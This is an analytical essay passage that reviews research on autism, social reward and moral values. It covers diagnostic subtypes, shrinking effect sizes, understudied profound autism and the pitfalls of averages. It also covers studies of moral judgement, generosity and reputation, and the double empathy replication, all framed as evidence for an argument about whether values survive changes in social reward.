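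The table is evidence against the idea that autism varies only from mild to severe. Children in the largest class have marked social difficulties but no delays, while many in the third class have delays but relatively little anxiety. However, the questionnaires record behaviour, so they cannot show whether children in one class find company less rewarding than children in another do.

Zhang, Grove and colleagues (2025), in *Polygenic and developmental profiles of autism differ by age at diagnosis*, followed autistic children in one British and two Australian cohorts, using a questionnaire that parents filled in repeatedly. They found two typical paths. Some children had difficulties from early childhood, which stayed level or eased slightly. Others had fewer difficulties at first and more from late childhood onwards. In two of the three cohorts, children on the second path were clearly more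 likely to be diagnosed late.

Genetic data on more than 40,000 autistic people from Denmark and the United States suggest that the second group does not simply have a milder form of the same condition that takes longer to notice. If it did, the same genetic variants should be at work in both groups. The team instead found two sets of genetic influences with a correlation of only 0.38, where 1 would mean that the influences were identical. The set associated with early diagnosis was also linked to weaker social and communication skills in early childhood. The other set overlapped much more with ADHD, depression and post-traumatic stress disorder. But common variants explained only about 11% of the variation in age at diagnosis, and the researchers describe a gradient, without a sharp boundary between two kinds of autism.

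This matters for the first premise of the robustness argument, which requires social reward to have differed since early childhood. A woman whose difficulties emerged at twelve is a doubtful case because her social reward may have been ordinary while she learned to care about other people. It may also have differed without anyone noticing, since the questionnaire does not cover all the core traits of autism, let alone reward. Readers cannot tell how many participants in a study of values are doubtful cases like this unless the study reports when they were diagnosed.

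In an August 2026 editorial, Frith argues that the evidence justifies splitting the autism diagnosis, because people diagnosed early and people diagnosed late now have too little in common for one label to make sense. She cites Swedish records in which males outnumber females by about three to one among people diagnosed before 15, but only slightly among those diagnosed later. She suspects that many in the later group belong in another diagnostic category, possibly one not yet named.

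The National Autistic Society, a British charity, called subtypes "entirely theoretical" in *Our response to Professor Dame Uta Frith's new paper* (2026) and warned that new divisions could bring stigma and cause people to lose support. In *How many autism subtypes are there?* (2026), Thinking Person's Guide to Autism lists recent studies that found two, three or four subtypes, often different ones each time, and asks whether such divisions are useful at all.

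The genetic results support Frith only in part. The correlation of 0.38 is low, but the genetic influences on early- and later-diagnosed autism still overlap. Zhang and colleagues also found that they could not reproduce the influences on later-diagnosed autism by combining the genetics of early-diagnosed autism with those of six mental-health conditions, including ADHD and depression. This counts against the simplest version of the misdiagnosis theory. Whether autism comes in two kinds, four kinds or a continuous range matters little for an argument about values, because in each case a finding from one sample may not hold in another.

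### Autistic and comparison groups have become more alike

Samples also differ from one decade to another. Rødgaard, Jensen and colleagues (2019), in *Temporal Changes in Effect Sizes*, collected studies from 11 earlier meta-analyses, with nearly 28,000 participants. The studies covered seven known differences between autistic and comparison groups, including recognising emotions, understanding other minds, planning and brain size. All seven shrank over the years, five of them significantly, and those five fell by between 45% and more than 80% from 2000 to 2015. The estimated gap in understanding other minds narrowed by 0.045 standard deviations a year, or nearly 0.7 over the whole period.

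The researchers suspect that the widening of the diagnosis caused the decline. They found no significant trend in similar studies of schizophrenia, which has not become more common, and changes in the quality of the autism studies did not explain the decline. They also cite a Swedish study of children aged 7 to 12, in which those diagnosed in 2014 had symptom scores 50% lower than those diagnosed in 2004.

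Rødgaard and colleagues did not examine research on emotion and reward, so we can't assume that differences in social reward have shrunk at the same rate. If they have, people in a recent sample may have ordinary values because many of them respond to social rewards in the ordinary way.

### The people missing from the studies

Recent samples also leave out many of the autistic people who need the most support. In 2021 a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* proposed the term "profound autism" for people who need round-the-clock care throughout their lives. The best current estimate of their share comes from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which puts it at nearly 17% of autistic eight-year-olds in the United States, according to The Transmitter's *Prevalence of profound autism declines with new definition* (2026). These children have everyday skills far below their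 age, together with either an IQ below 50 or little or no speech. The agency's 2023 estimate was 27%, and a more precise definition accounts for at least part of the drop.

Intellectual disability has meanwhile become much less common among people diagnosed with autism. Frith cites a Swedish study in which the share fell from 55.8% of cases in 2001 to 6.7% in 2020. The 2020 share is lower than the American figure, even though intellectual disability is the broader category. This is probably because the American count covers only eight-year-olds, and people first diagnosed as teenagers or adults seldom have an intellectual disability.

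Most recent research has concentrated on autistic people with strong language and cognitive abilities, according to a research group's abstract in *Defining Profound Autism* (Pitney, 2026). Even studies meant to represent a whole population can miss autistic people with weaker abilities. Zhang and colleagues found no intellectual disability among the autistic children in the British and Australian cohorts who had taken cognitive tests. They think this is probably because families of children with intellectual disabilities take part less often.

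The methods exclude some people. The coin-and-smile game requires players to follow its rules while lying still in a scanner, and a typical test of moral judgement requires them to follow a story and answer questions about it. Anyone who cannot do these things contributes no data, however unusual their response to other people may be.

The people with the largest differences in social reward may therefore be the least studied. The broadly affected class gives this some support, because its members had the most social difficulties and high rates of cognitive impairment and limited language. But the social/behavioural class also had marked social difficulties, without developmental delays, so researchers can reach at least some people who are socially very different. Including people with intellectual disability would make results harder to interpret, because if they answered moral questions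 differently, the cause could be language or reasoning rather than reward.

In *Profound Concerns about “Profound Autism”*, Kapp (2023) objects to the label. Kapp argues that people who speak very little can communicate, especially with a responsive partner, and that they need nonverbal tests to show what they can do. If Kapp is right, part of the gap in the evidence comes from the tests researchers have chosen, and different tests could close some of it.

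### How an average can mislead

A hypothetical example shows how much these differences could matter. In one fifth of an autistic group, social reward is 1.5 standard deviations lower than in the comparison group, and scores on a test of values all differ by 1 standard deviation in the same direction. The other four fifths match the comparison group on both measures.

| | Social reward | Values |
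|---|---|---|
| One fifth of the autistic group | 1.5 lower | 1.0 different |
| The other four fifths | No difference | No difference |
| **Average of the whole group** | **0.3 lower** | **0.2 different** |
| Chance of detecting the average difference with 20 people per group | About 14% | About 9% |

The averages, 0.3 and 0.2, are a fifth of 1.5 and a fifth of 1. A psychologist who tests 20 autistic people and 20 others will probably miss both differences. With groups of that size, chance moves the gap between two averages by about 0.32 standard deviations (the square root of 2/20) from one study to the next. A gap normally has to be about twice that, roughly 0.64, to be statistically significant. The true gap in values is 0.2, so the study would detect it only about 9% of the time. To detect it 80% of the time, the psychologist would need around 400 people in each group.

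Suppose another team measures social reward in as many people as Baumeister and colleagues scanned. That team would detect the lower average about three times in four. If it did, someone who read both papers would probably conclude that autistic people have altered social reward and intact values. That conclusion would be wrong for this invented group, because the people whose social reward differs are the same people whose values differ, and the rest are typical in both respects.

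Nobody knows how closely real autistic groups resemble this one. The largest gap in the European study, 0.44 standard deviations, would appear if every autistic participant responded 0.44 less than they otherwise would, or if a fifth of them responded 2.2 less and the others responded normally. The average cannot distinguish these cases, although a plot of individual scores might. This problem especially affects reward research because its average differences are small. *The meaning of significant mean group differences for biomarker discovery* compares one meta-analysis from each of several fields, and gives effect sizes of 0.8 to 1.1 for understanding other minds but only 0.025 to 0.42 for brain scans of reward.

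Manalili, Pearson and colleagues (2023) point out in *From Puzzle to Progress* that many neurodivergent people have no formal diagnosis, so a comparison group that researchers take to be neurotypical may include some of them. If some of its members are autistic, the measured differences between autistic and non-autistic people will be too small.

A nonsignificant result is therefore not enough to show that autistic people's values are "intact". Even if the psychologist with 20 people per group found no gap, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 0.6 standard deviations in each direction. An average gap of 0.6 could mean that a fifth of the group differed enormously, by 3 standard deviations, and the rest did not differ at all. To justify "intact", a study has to be large enough to rule out any difference that would matter and show that the result holds for the people with altered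 reward.

An average can also make a difference seem more widespread than it is. If a large study found that autistic people's values differed by 0.2 standard deviations on average, four fifths of the group might still have entirely typical values, so someone making the missing-instincts argument could not treat the result as a fact about autistic people in general.

### What a better study would measure

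The best remedy is to measure reward and values in the same people. Unruh and Mosconi report that researchers rarely do this even for reward and cognition, which are much easier to test together. In the invented group, social reward and values would correlate at about 0.19 among the autistic members. A study of 200 autistic people who took both tests would detect this correlation about three-quarters of the time. If a team instead compared the values of those 200 people with the values of 200 others, it would find a difference only about half the time, and it could not tell whether the difference was related to reward.

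Such a study would need several measurements from each participant:

- **Social reward**, alongside a non-social reward for comparison. It should test how hard people will work for each as well as how their brains respond.
- **Sensory strain and social anxiety**, so that researchers do not mistake either for weak social reward.
- **Values**, including choices that cost the participant something, since a person can learn the expected answer to a moral question.
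- **Language, IQ, age at diagnosis and conditions such as ADHD**, so that researchers can check whether these explain the result.

At least some of the tests should work without speech. The most informative participants would be those who find social interaction least rewarding. If their values matched those of other people with similar language and IQ, the first two premises of the robustness argument would for the first time have evidence from the same individuals. If their values differed more the less rewarding they found social interaction, that would count against the argument even before it was applied to AI.

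## What autistic people value and how they judge right and wrong

The robustness argument also assumes that autistic people hold human values, such as concern for other people's welfare, fairness and honesty. Psychologists have run experiments on morality in autism for about thirty years, but few measure values directly. Most ask people to sort rules, rate the actions of characters in stories or divide small sums of money. A person's answers to any of these could be typical even if they cared about nobody, or unusual even if their values were ordinary.

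Consider a man who finds a lost wallet in an empty car park. His response involves at least four things:

- **Knowing the rule.** He knows that keeping the wallet is wrong, and wrong in a different way from parking across two bays.
- **Judging an act.** He can say how much blame a thief deserves, and how much less a person deserves who picked up the wallet by mistake.
- **Caring about the outcome.** It bothers him that the owner may have no money to get home.
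- **Acting when no one is watching.** He hands the wallet in, although nobody would ever know if he kept it.

Values are mainly a matter of caring and acting, but knowing the rules and judging cases are easier to test. A swindler may know the rules and judge cases well without caring about his victims, and a kind person may blame others too harshly. The paper *Visual Encoding of Social Cues Contributes to Moral Reasoning in Autism* divides moral reasoning into understanding, judgement, decision-making and justification, which leaves out caring.

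### Knowing a moral rule from a convention

In 1996 the psychologist James Blair tested whether autistic children could tell moral rules, such as not hitting another child, from conventional ones, such as not talking in class. Most children think that hitting would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it, but that talking would then be fine. The autistic children in Blair's study made this distinction too, even those who failed tests of whether they understood that other people can have false beliefs.

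Later researchers have mostly agreed. In *Impaired theory of mind for moral judgment in high-functioning autism*, Moran, Young and colleagues (2011) take such results to mean that autistic and neurotypical people share a basic understanding of right and wrong. *Visual Encoding of Social Cues Contributes to Moral Reasoning in Autism* mentions an exception, a study in which autistic participants did not distinguish moral offences from offences against hygiene.

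Margoni and Surian (2016), in *Mental State Understanding and Moral Judgment in Children with Autistic Spectrum Disorder*, suggest that autistic children may pass the test by attending to consequences. Someone gets hurt in the stories about hitting but not in the stories about talking, so a child can answer correctly without considering anyone's intentions. This only slightly weakens the robustness argument, because a child who thinks hitting is wrong because it hurts has grasped the main point. A bigger problem is that adults tell children from an early age not to hit each other, so a child could have learned the answer without minding whether anyone gets hurt.

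### Judging accidents

Many autistic adults pass the standard tests of understanding other minds, perhaps because they have worked out how to solve them. Moran and colleagues wanted a test that nobody could pass in this way, so they chose moral questions with no agreed answer. Thirteen autistic adults and 15 others read short stories and rated how morally permissible the main character's action was. In one story, the character is in a chemical factory and takes a white powder for sugar. The stories varied what the character believed and what happened:

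| | Nobody is harmed | Someone dies |
|---|---|---|
| **Believes the act is harmless** | Neutral act | Accidental harm |
| **Believes the act will do harm** | Attempted harm | Intentional harm |

The two groups gave similar ratings to neutral acts, attempted harm and intentional harm, but the autistic group judged accidental harm less permissible. Across all the stories with innocent beliefs, the comparison group's average rating was 5.54 and the autistic group's was 4.59. The comparison group also judged attempted harm clearly worse than accidental harm. The autistic group did not reliably rate the two differently, but with 13 people the researchers could easily have missed a real difference.

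Moran and colleagues call this an impairment in using information about other people's minds, but acknowledge that the task has no truly correct answers and that neurotypical people disagree about how much blame an accident deserves. A reader might reasonably think it careless to give a stranger unlabelled powder from a chemical factory. People who judge accidents harshly also give the victim's death more weight than usual, which doesn't suggest indifference to others.

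Graphic descriptions of harm usually make people punish intentional harm more severely, but not accidental harm, where the innocent intention overrides the emotion. *Emotional descriptions increase accidental harm punishment and its cortico-limbic signatures* reports that in autistic participants, they increase punishment for accidents too. If these participants had simply been applying a rule that causing a death is wrong, more vivid accounts of the victim's injuries should have made no difference.

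The difference over accidents reappears in *Dual process in moral decision making in autistic adults without intellectual disability* (2025). Thirty autistic adults and 31 others answered six dilemmas twice, first immediately and then after 20 seconds' thought. One dilemma was about a man who could steal a drug to save his wife, and another was about an accidental collision. The groups mostly made the same decisions, but they disagreed about how acceptable the accidental act was and often justified the same decision differently.

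This broadly agrees with a 2019 systematic review by Erin Dempsey and colleagues. *Why Autistic Sociality is Different* (Caldwell-Harris and Schwartz, 2023) reports that the review found autistic people judge whether someone acted rightly or wrongly much as other people do.

### Dilemmas and the effect of alexithymia

People can give similar answers from different motives. In *Divergent roles of autistic and alexithymic traits in utilitarian moral judgments*, Patil, Melsbach and colleagues (2016) asked autistic adults about emotionally charged dilemmas in which they could personally harm someone to produce a better result overall. A "utilitarian" answer accepts the harm. The autistic group's answers looked typical, but the researchers found two opposing influences behind them.

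One influence was alexithymia, difficulty identifying and describing one's own emotions, which is common in autism but distinct from it. People with stronger alexithymic traits felt less concern for the victim and were more willing to accept the harm, whereas people with stronger autistic traits were less willing, apparently because they found such situations more distressing. If, for example, autistic traits lowered a group's willingness to do harm by 0.3 standard deviations and alexithymia raised it by 0.3, the group's average would match everyone else's, even though few of its members reached their answers in the typical way.

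This may help explain why studies of moral dilemmas contradict one another. In *Selective impairment of cognitive empathy for moral judgment in adults*, autistic participants gave utilitarian answers more often than the comparison group and reported weaker emotional reactions. A sample with a lot of alexithymia would probably do both, but the answers alone can't show whether alexithymia explains the result.

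The distinction between autism and alexithymia matters for the robustness argument because either could explain a finding of reduced concern. *The Impact of Autism Spectrum Disorder and Alexithymia on Judgments* (Brewer, Marsh and colleagues, 2015) cites research that attributes emotional difficulties in autism to alexithymia. Many autistic people do not have alexithymia, and some non-autistic people do. Researchers who find less concern for victims in an autistic group therefore need to measure alexithymia before they attribute the difference to autism.

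The results of Patil and colleagues also give a reason not to rely on matching answers. Two people may both refuse to push a man off a bridge, one because the scene is upsetting and the other for the man's sake, but only the second refusal is evidence of concern for him.

### Caring about other people

Psychologists distinguish cognitive empathy, working out what someone else thinks or feels, from affective empathy, responding with an appropriate emotion. The review *Why (and how) should we study the interplay between emotional arousal* describes autistic people without intellectual disability as having normal bodily responses to other people's suffering but difficulty understanding other minds. Bodily responses are useful evidence because they are hard to fake, though they do not show whether someone feels sympathy or distress.

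The largest comparison of moral values is by Greenberg, Holt and colleagues (2024), in *Moral foundations in autistic people and people with systemizing minds*. They gave 307 autistic and 415 non-autistic adults the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which asks how relevant various considerations are to deciding what is right, such as whether someone suffered emotionally. It covers five areas of moral concern, called foundations:

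- **Care:** protecting the vulnerable and disliking harm
- **Fairness:** treating people justly and giving them what they are owed
- **Loyalty:** putting the interests of one's own group first
- **Authority:** respecting leaders and social order
- **Sanctity:** keeping some things pure or holy

Autistic and non-autistic people did not differ significantly on Care, among either women or men. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the samples were large enough to rule out an average difference of more than about 0.4 standard deviations, although the average could hide a small minority with very different values. Autistic people also had about the same affective empathy as non-autistic people, but lower cognitive empathy. In both groups, people with more affective empathy scored higher on Care.

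On the other foundations, autistic women scored higher than other women on Fairness and lower on Loyalty and Authority, each by roughly a third of a standard deviation. Autistic men did not differ significantly from other men on any foundation. The paper's abstract reports lower scores on Loyalty, Authority and Sanctity for autistic people in general, which goes beyond these results.

Loustau, Dungan and Young (2024), in *Reduced Reporting of Social Comparison Emotions and Valuation of Group-Based Morals*, found a clearer difference. After a small in-person study, they registered their predictions in advance and gave a version of the same questionnaire to 205 autistic people and 238 others online. On a six-point scale, the autistic group rated Loyalty, Authority and Purity 0.36 points lower than the others, and Care and Fairness 0.30 points higher. Both figures are adjusted for age, gender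 and political views. Political views matter here because conservatives tend to rate Loyalty, Authority and Purity more highly. The autistic group included people who identified as autistic without a diagnosis, and their values may differ from those of people with one.

The evidence from children is thinner. *Moral Foundations Theory Among Autistic and Neurotypical Children* (Dempsey, Moore and colleagues, 2022), a study designed together with autistic people, tested 25 autistic and 23 neurotypical children. The two groups endorsed the foundations to a similar extent, but with so few children, the study could easily have missed a gap as large as the one among adults.

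The questionnaires are good evidence that autistic adults who can complete them care about harm and fairness as much as other people do. They may give less weight to group loyalty and to authority. The lower weight on loyalty could come from social experience rather than from an unusual reward function. Greenberg and colleagues point out that many autistic people are socially isolated, sometimes because others exclude them, and anyone might value groups less after being excluded from several.

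### Giving when someone is watching

Questionnaires record what people say they value. Researchers studying what people do have mostly used experiments with real money, and some have tested whether people behave better when others are watching.

*Insensitivity to social reputation in autism* (Izuma, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2011) reports the charity experiment mentioned earlier, in which autistic adults gave no more when watched than when alone, while the comparison group gave more when watched. The donations were real. Both groups did better on an attention task when watched, so the autistic participants had not simply ignored the observer. But the study had only ten autistic adults and 11 others, according to NEJM Clinician.

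In Caltech's announcement of the study, senior researcher Ralph Adolphs said that thinking about what others think of us "seems to be completely lacking" in autism. Later work does not support such a strong claim. In *Reputation management*, Cage, Pellicano and colleagues (2013) repeated the comparison with 19 autistic and 20 other adults, but gave some of them a practical reason to impress the observer, who could later give them money. The researchers concluded that autistic adults can manage their reputation but are less inclined to do so.

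The results for children are more confusing. In *Reputation Management in Children on the Autism Spectrum*, children shared points with an anonymous player in an online game. The autistic children gave fewer points when observed, while the typical children gave about the same whether or not they were observed. When their reputation was more openly at risk, some autistic children acted to protect it, and the two groups no longer differed.

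An autistic person's weak response to an audience may reflect greater difficulty working out what an observer thinks, rather than a weaker version of what Byrnes calls Approval Reward. According to the review *Audience effects*, around 30% of autistic people also have social anxiety disorder, which should make an audience matter more to them.

The typical audience effect is also less dependable than these experiments imply. In *Green when seen*, a study of the general population, participants could give up to two euros to an environmental organisation. They gave an average of €0.51 when observed and €0.52 when not. If neurotypical people often ignore observers too, they may differ less from autistic people than Izuma and colleagues' result suggests.

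The experiments are still useful for the robustness argument. Someone who gives as much in private as in public is not giving to win an observer's approval. But approval may have helped to form the habit years earlier, and an hour-long experiment cannot test that.

### Refusing money for a bad cause

The most striking result on moral action comes from Brazil. Hu, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *Right Temporoparietal Junction Underlies Avoidance of Moral Transgression in Autism Spectrum Disorder*, gave 20 autistic people and 28 others, aged 14 to 25, a long series of offers to accept or reject. There were two kinds:

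1. The participant would lose between 1 and 8 reais, and a children's charity would receive between 4 and 32.
2. The participant would gain between 1 and 8 reais, and an organisation that exterminates street dogs and cats would receive between 4 and 32.

Participants made some choices in private and others in front of a witness. They knew the researchers would carry out one choice, picked at random.

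The groups did not differ significantly in their willingness to pay for the children's charity. The comparison group made slightly more moral choices when watched, but the autistic group did not. The main difference was that, in private, autistic participants were much more likely to refuse the money for killing animals. Hu and colleagues report that the autistic group's odds of refusing were 64 times as high, but the published standard error implies that the true ratio could plausibly be from about 3 to more than 1,000.

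Both groups strongly disliked the organisation. On a scale from 0 to 10, the autistic group's average liking for it was 0.0 and the comparison group's was 0.3. They agreed about what was bad but differed in what they would do for money, so a researcher who had asked only for opinions would have found almost no difference between them.

To explain the choices, the researchers fitted a model in which the value of an offer is the participant's own gain times one weight plus the organisation's gain times another. In an invented example, a person with weights of +1 and −0.2 would accept 8 reais if the organisation got 4, because 8 − 0.8 is positive. A person with weights of +0.2 and −0.6 would refuse the same offer, because 1.6 − 2.4 is negative. According to the researchers, the autistic participants judged both the organisation's gain and their own profit more severely.

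Hu and colleagues describe this as inflexibly following a moral rule. NeuroClastic's *Autistic people care too much research says* objects that the researchers treated a good trait as a symptom because autistic people have it. Caldwell-Harris and Schwartz make the same complaint and compare the offers to bribes. The objection to the researchers' language is fair. A refusal to profit from the killing of animals does not usually need a medical explanation, and one could equally ask why the comparison group took the money.

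The experiment does not show whether participants refused because of a rule or out of concern for the animals. It was also a mild test of principle, since eight reais were worth about $1.60 and nobody gave up much by refusing.

### Rules and exceptions

The wider literature on rules is uncertain in the same way. *Practical Wisdom and the Value of Cognitive Diversity* (Jefferson and Sifferd, 2022) describes moral reasoning in autism as more focused on rules and less sensitive to context. In one example, a young autistic man considering the case of an unemployed mother who steals a little food for her children insisted that the police should arrest her. In another, an autistic boy was upset that his family kept eating chocolate made with palm oil although they knew that palm oil farming destroys forests.

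The young man seems to have missed something that matters, while the boy noticed something that his family had found convenient to forget. Jefferson and Sifferd argue that the same habit of mind lies behind both, and that flexibility has its own drawbacks, since people who are good at finding exceptions often make them for themselves. These are anecdotes, but they show why strictness about rules is poor evidence that someone does not care, since the boy would have seen no point in his rule about chocolate if he had not cared about the forests.

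### Generosity towards strangers

Most people share more with friends than with strangers. Forbes, Hughes and colleagues (2025), in *Increased prosocial value orientation in autistic adults*, tested whether autistic people do so to the same degree. 37 autistic and 38 non-autistic adults divided money between themselves and six other people of varying closeness, including the person they felt closest to, an acquaintance whose name they had forgotten, and a complete stranger. The researchers paid out a random selection of the choices.

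They converted each set of choices into an angle, where a larger angle means more generosity. An angle of 0° describes someone who looks only to their own gain, and 45° someone who treats the other person's gain as equal to their own. These were the averages:

| Recipient | Autistic group | Non-autistic group |
|---|---|---|
| Closest person | 39.6° | 40.5° |
| Person whose name they had forgotten | 20.4° | 7.8° |
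| Complete stranger | 15.3° | 6.0° |

The groups were equally generous to the people closest to them. Both were less generous to people more distant from them, but the drop was less steep in the autistic group. The difference for the half-forgotten acquaintance was large (*d* = 0.78). The difference for the stranger was moderate (*d* = 0.52), but it was not significant once the researchers corrected for making six comparisons.

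Autistic people often prefer sameness, so they might have appeared generous by repeating one answer. Forbes and colleagues ruled this out by using questions in which the same position on the scale divided the money differently each time. They also found that the two groups varied their answers across recipients equally often. Earlier studies in Japan and Germany had found the same pattern of generosity, so this is one of the better-replicated results on values in autism. But another study found that autistic teenagers and young adults were less generous than others towards people close to them.

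A second contrary result comes from *Reduced social preferences in autism* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2012), in which 16 autistic adults and a comparison group could donate real money to 50 charities. The autistic group gave less overall, and the gap was largest for charities that help people rather than animals or the environment. They also distinguished less among the charities that help people. Lower income could explain smaller donations in general, but not why the gap was largest for those charities.

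Forbes and colleagues suggest that their participants were applying a norm of fairness more consistently than other people do. If so, the two results may be compatible, because an equal split is an obvious standard of fairness when two people share a sum of money, but there is no obvious standard for a fair gift to a famine charity. This explanation is untested, and the charity study remains the best evidence here against the second premise. It should carry less weight than the study by Forbes and colleagues, though, because it has fewer than half as many autistic participants and no listed replication, whereas the results on sharing come from three countries.

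### Status and comparison with others

Caldwell-Harris and Schwartz propose that autistic people are less interested in competing for status than non-autistic people and more uncomfortable with hierarchy. They base this "reduced status-seeking hypothesis" partly on books, blogs and forum posts by autistic people, and say they found no research directly on the question.

Research on whether autistic people conform is mixed. In a classic test, people judge the lengths of lines after hearing others give an obviously wrong answer, and Caldwell-Harris and Schwartz report that autistic children were much less likely than others to go along with the error. In a memory test, however, autistic adults changed their answers to agree with other people as often as anyone else did. Caldwell-Harris and Schwartz suggest this is because it makes sense to trust one's own eyes about a line in plain view, whereas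 four other people may well remember a list of words better. They also mention autistic people who want to join the army and seem to accept its hierarchy.

Loustau and colleagues tested envy and pleasure at others' misfortune, two emotions that depend on comparing oneself with others. Participants imagined being someone with certain goals, then read about a similar but far more successful character. They rated their envy of the character's good fortune and their pleasure at the character's setbacks. The researchers subtracted the same ratings for a less comparable character, to allow for people who give high or low ratings to everything. Autistic participants reported less of both emotions.

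They may really have felt less, but people with alexithymia have trouble identifying their emotions, which could also have lowered the ratings. In an older study that Loustau and colleagues describe, autistic children spoke and acted about as jealously as other children but found jealousy harder to explain. A third study avoided part of this problem by asking only how satisfied people were with their winnings in a game. Autistic players' satisfaction depended less than non-autistic players' on whether they were comparing their winnings with another player's.

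If the hypothesis is correct, it complicates the robustness argument. Interest in status, loyalty to a group and deference to authority are human values too, even if less admirable than kindness. According to the first premise, autistic people find other people's company or approval less rewarding. The values that seem weaker in autism are roughly the ones we would expect approval to support, while concern about harm and fairness seems as strong as in anyone else. This would be evidence that some values survive a change in social reward and others do not.

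The evidence is too weak to show that reward is the cause. Caldwell-Harris and Schwartz offer several other explanations, including that autistic people tend to concentrate on a few absorbing interests, which leaves less attention for working out who is important. No study described here measured social reward and loyalty in the same people.

### How closely the tasks measure values

*Relationships between personal human values and social value orientation* summarises the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's demanding definition of values as goals that a person considers important, that apply across many situations, and that the person ranks against one another. Schwartz lists ten values, including benevolence, universalism, tradition, security, achievement, power and pleasure.

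None of the experiments comes close to covering all of these. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire is about what makes an action right or wrong, so it reveals little about how much someone wants success or an exciting life. Forbes and colleagues' money-sharing task measures how people treat others in one kind of exchange. Moran and colleagues measured blame, which depends as much on a person's views about responsibility as on what they care about. Blair's test is furthest from measuring values, since a child can pass it by knowing what adults disapprove of.

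Evidence about honesty is especially indirect. Caldwell-Harris and Schwartz cite autistic people's own accounts of disliking lies and suggest that a strong sense of fairness can lead autistic employees to report wrongdoing at work. Whistleblowers may lose their jobs, so a careful comparison of who reports wrongdoing would be a much harder test of values than an offer worth $1.60.

One line of research suggests that small tests might be more informative about autistic people than about others. Jefferson and Sifferd describe an experiment in which people choose between a job that pays $6.60 an hour with a 20-minute commute and one that pays $8.20 with a 60-minute commute. Adding a third job that pays $6.20 with a 30-minute commute makes many people more likely to choose the first, though it should make no difference because it is worse than the first in both respects. People with more autistic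 traits are less prone to such effects. If the same is true of moral choices, autistic people's answers in the laboratory may predict what they would do elsewhere better than other people's answers do, though researchers would have to follow people outside the laboratory to find out.

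## What autistic people say about their own motives

In laboratory tasks, researchers can see what people choose but have to guess why, as with the autistic Brazilians who refused money from an organisation that kills street animals. The obvious next step is to ask autistic people why they make such choices.

Testimony helps most when different motives lead to the same behaviour. Someone who turns down dinner in a crowded restaurant can say whether the reason is the company or the noise. Testimony helps much less with infancy, which nobody remembers. This is a serious limit because the social motivation theory and the robustness argument both depend on what people found rewarding as small children.

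### Looking uninterested and being uninterested

Jaswal and Akhtar (2018) made the best-known case for taking seriously what autistic people say about their own motives in *Being versus appearing socially uninterested*. They argue that influential theories of autism infer a lack of social interest from four kinds of behaviour: little eye contact, infrequent pointing, repetitive movements such as hand-flapping, and echolalia (repeating someone else's words). Many autistic people say they are interested in others, and each behaviour could have another cause.

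Eye contact is the clearest example. Matthew Ward, a student at the University of Wisconsin, said he found other people's faces painful to look at, and his teachers sometimes thought he wasn't paying attention. Byrnes's post *The Intense World Theory of Autism* quotes him and Lars Perner, an autistic professor at San Diego State University, who finds eye contact "very draining". Jaswal and Akhtar cite a brain-scanning study in which regions beneath the cortex responded abnormally strongly when autistic people had to look at the eyes in a face. They also cite research finding that people in general remember things more easily when they look away.

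Repetitive movements can mislead an observer in the same way. An autistic reader of Byrnes's post said they coped with social situations "quite easily" as long as they could calm their nervous system with repetitive movement. The movement made it possible to stay in the conversation, but someone watching might take it as a sign that the reader had lost interest.

A boy with echolalia might ask his mother for a drink by saying "Do you want some juice?" because he has always heard that sentence just before the juice arrived. A child who has trouble planning movements might rarely point, even when there is a lot to share.

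If these explanations are right for even some children, researchers cannot infer a motive from the behaviour alone. An adult who wrongly thinks a child is uninterested also has less reason to talk to that child, who may then get less practice with people. The social motivation theory predicts the same lack of practice, but as a result of the child's weak interest rather than the adult's error.

The journal published replies alongside the article. Sue Fletcher-Watson and Catherine Crompton, who study autism at the University of Edinburgh, called theirs *Autistic people may lack social motivation, without being any less human*. A defence of autistic people that relied on their wanting company would leave out those who are content alone. Mirko Uljarević and colleagues complained that Jaswal and Akhtar were countering an imprecise theory with even more imprecision.

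That complaint is fair. "Social interest" can mean wanting friends, enjoying a smile, or turning towards a voice without thinking about it. An autistic woman who says she is lonely is the best authority on whether she wants friends, but she cannot report how her brain responded to voices when she was six months old.

This testimony is a problem for the robustness argument. If many autistic people have always wanted company as much as anyone else, their kindness did not develop despite a weaker social reward. Support for the argument would instead come from accounts by the people Fletcher-Watson and Crompton had in mind, if those people have never much wanted company but still care what happens to others.

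### The double empathy problem

Jaswal and Akhtar write mainly about mistakes that non-autistic people make about autistic people. Damian Milton, an autistic sociologist, had already built an account of autism around such mistakes in a 2012 paper. People usually understand each other by assuming that the other person thinks and reacts roughly as they do. When an autistic and a non-autistic person meet, that assumption fails and each misreads the other, which Milton called the "double empathy problem". But non-autistic people are the majority, and their way of communicating counts as normal, so people attribute the failure to the autistic person.

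*Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people* (Crompton, Foster and colleagues, 2025) summarises evidence that non-autistic people misread autistic people. In the studies it cites, non-autistic people struggled to identify autistic facial expressions and overestimated how egocentric autistic people are. They also quickly formed bad impressions of autistic people and were then less willing to talk to them. Autistic people report feeling more relaxed with other autistic people and tell them more about themselves. Crompton and colleagues caution that this research has consisted of single studies with fairly small samples.

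If mismatch causes the trouble, autistic people should communicate well with one another and badly only with non-autistic people. Crompton's group tested this in 2020 with a version of the children's game Telephone. A researcher told a story to the first person in a chain, who retold it to the second, and so on. The researchers counted how many details remained at each step. Some chains were entirely autistic, some were entirely non-autistic, and the rest alternated between autistic and non-autistic people.

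Chains of autistic people kept as many details as chains of non-autistic people, while mixed chains lost them faster. This result became one of the most cited pieces of evidence for Milton's account. For the 2025 study, the group repeated the experiment at three universities, added a factual passage, and did not tell some participants who in their chain was autistic.

| | 2020 study | 2025 study |
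|---|---|---|
| Participants | 72 adults | 311 adults |
| Chains | 9, of eight people each | 54 planned, of six people each |
| Autistic chains compared with non-autistic chains | About as accurate | About as accurate overall, but slightly faster loss of detail from the fictional story |
| Mixed chains | Less accurate than the others | As accurate as the others |
| Rapport | Lower in mixed chains | Highest in non-autistic chains, about equal in the other two |

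In the larger study, autistic adults again passed information to one another about as well as non-autistic adults did, but the breakdown between the two groups did not reappear. Its absence was unlikely to be bad luck, because the sample was large enough to give a 95% chance of detecting an effect a third smaller than the original one. The data were also more likely under a model that ignored the type of chain than under one that included it, by a factor of about eight for the fictional story and 125 for the factual passage.

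Crompton and colleagues suggest that their second sample was more varied in age, ethnicity and other respects, and that these differences may have obscured the effect of autism. They also suggest that younger autistic participants may have tried harder to fit in.

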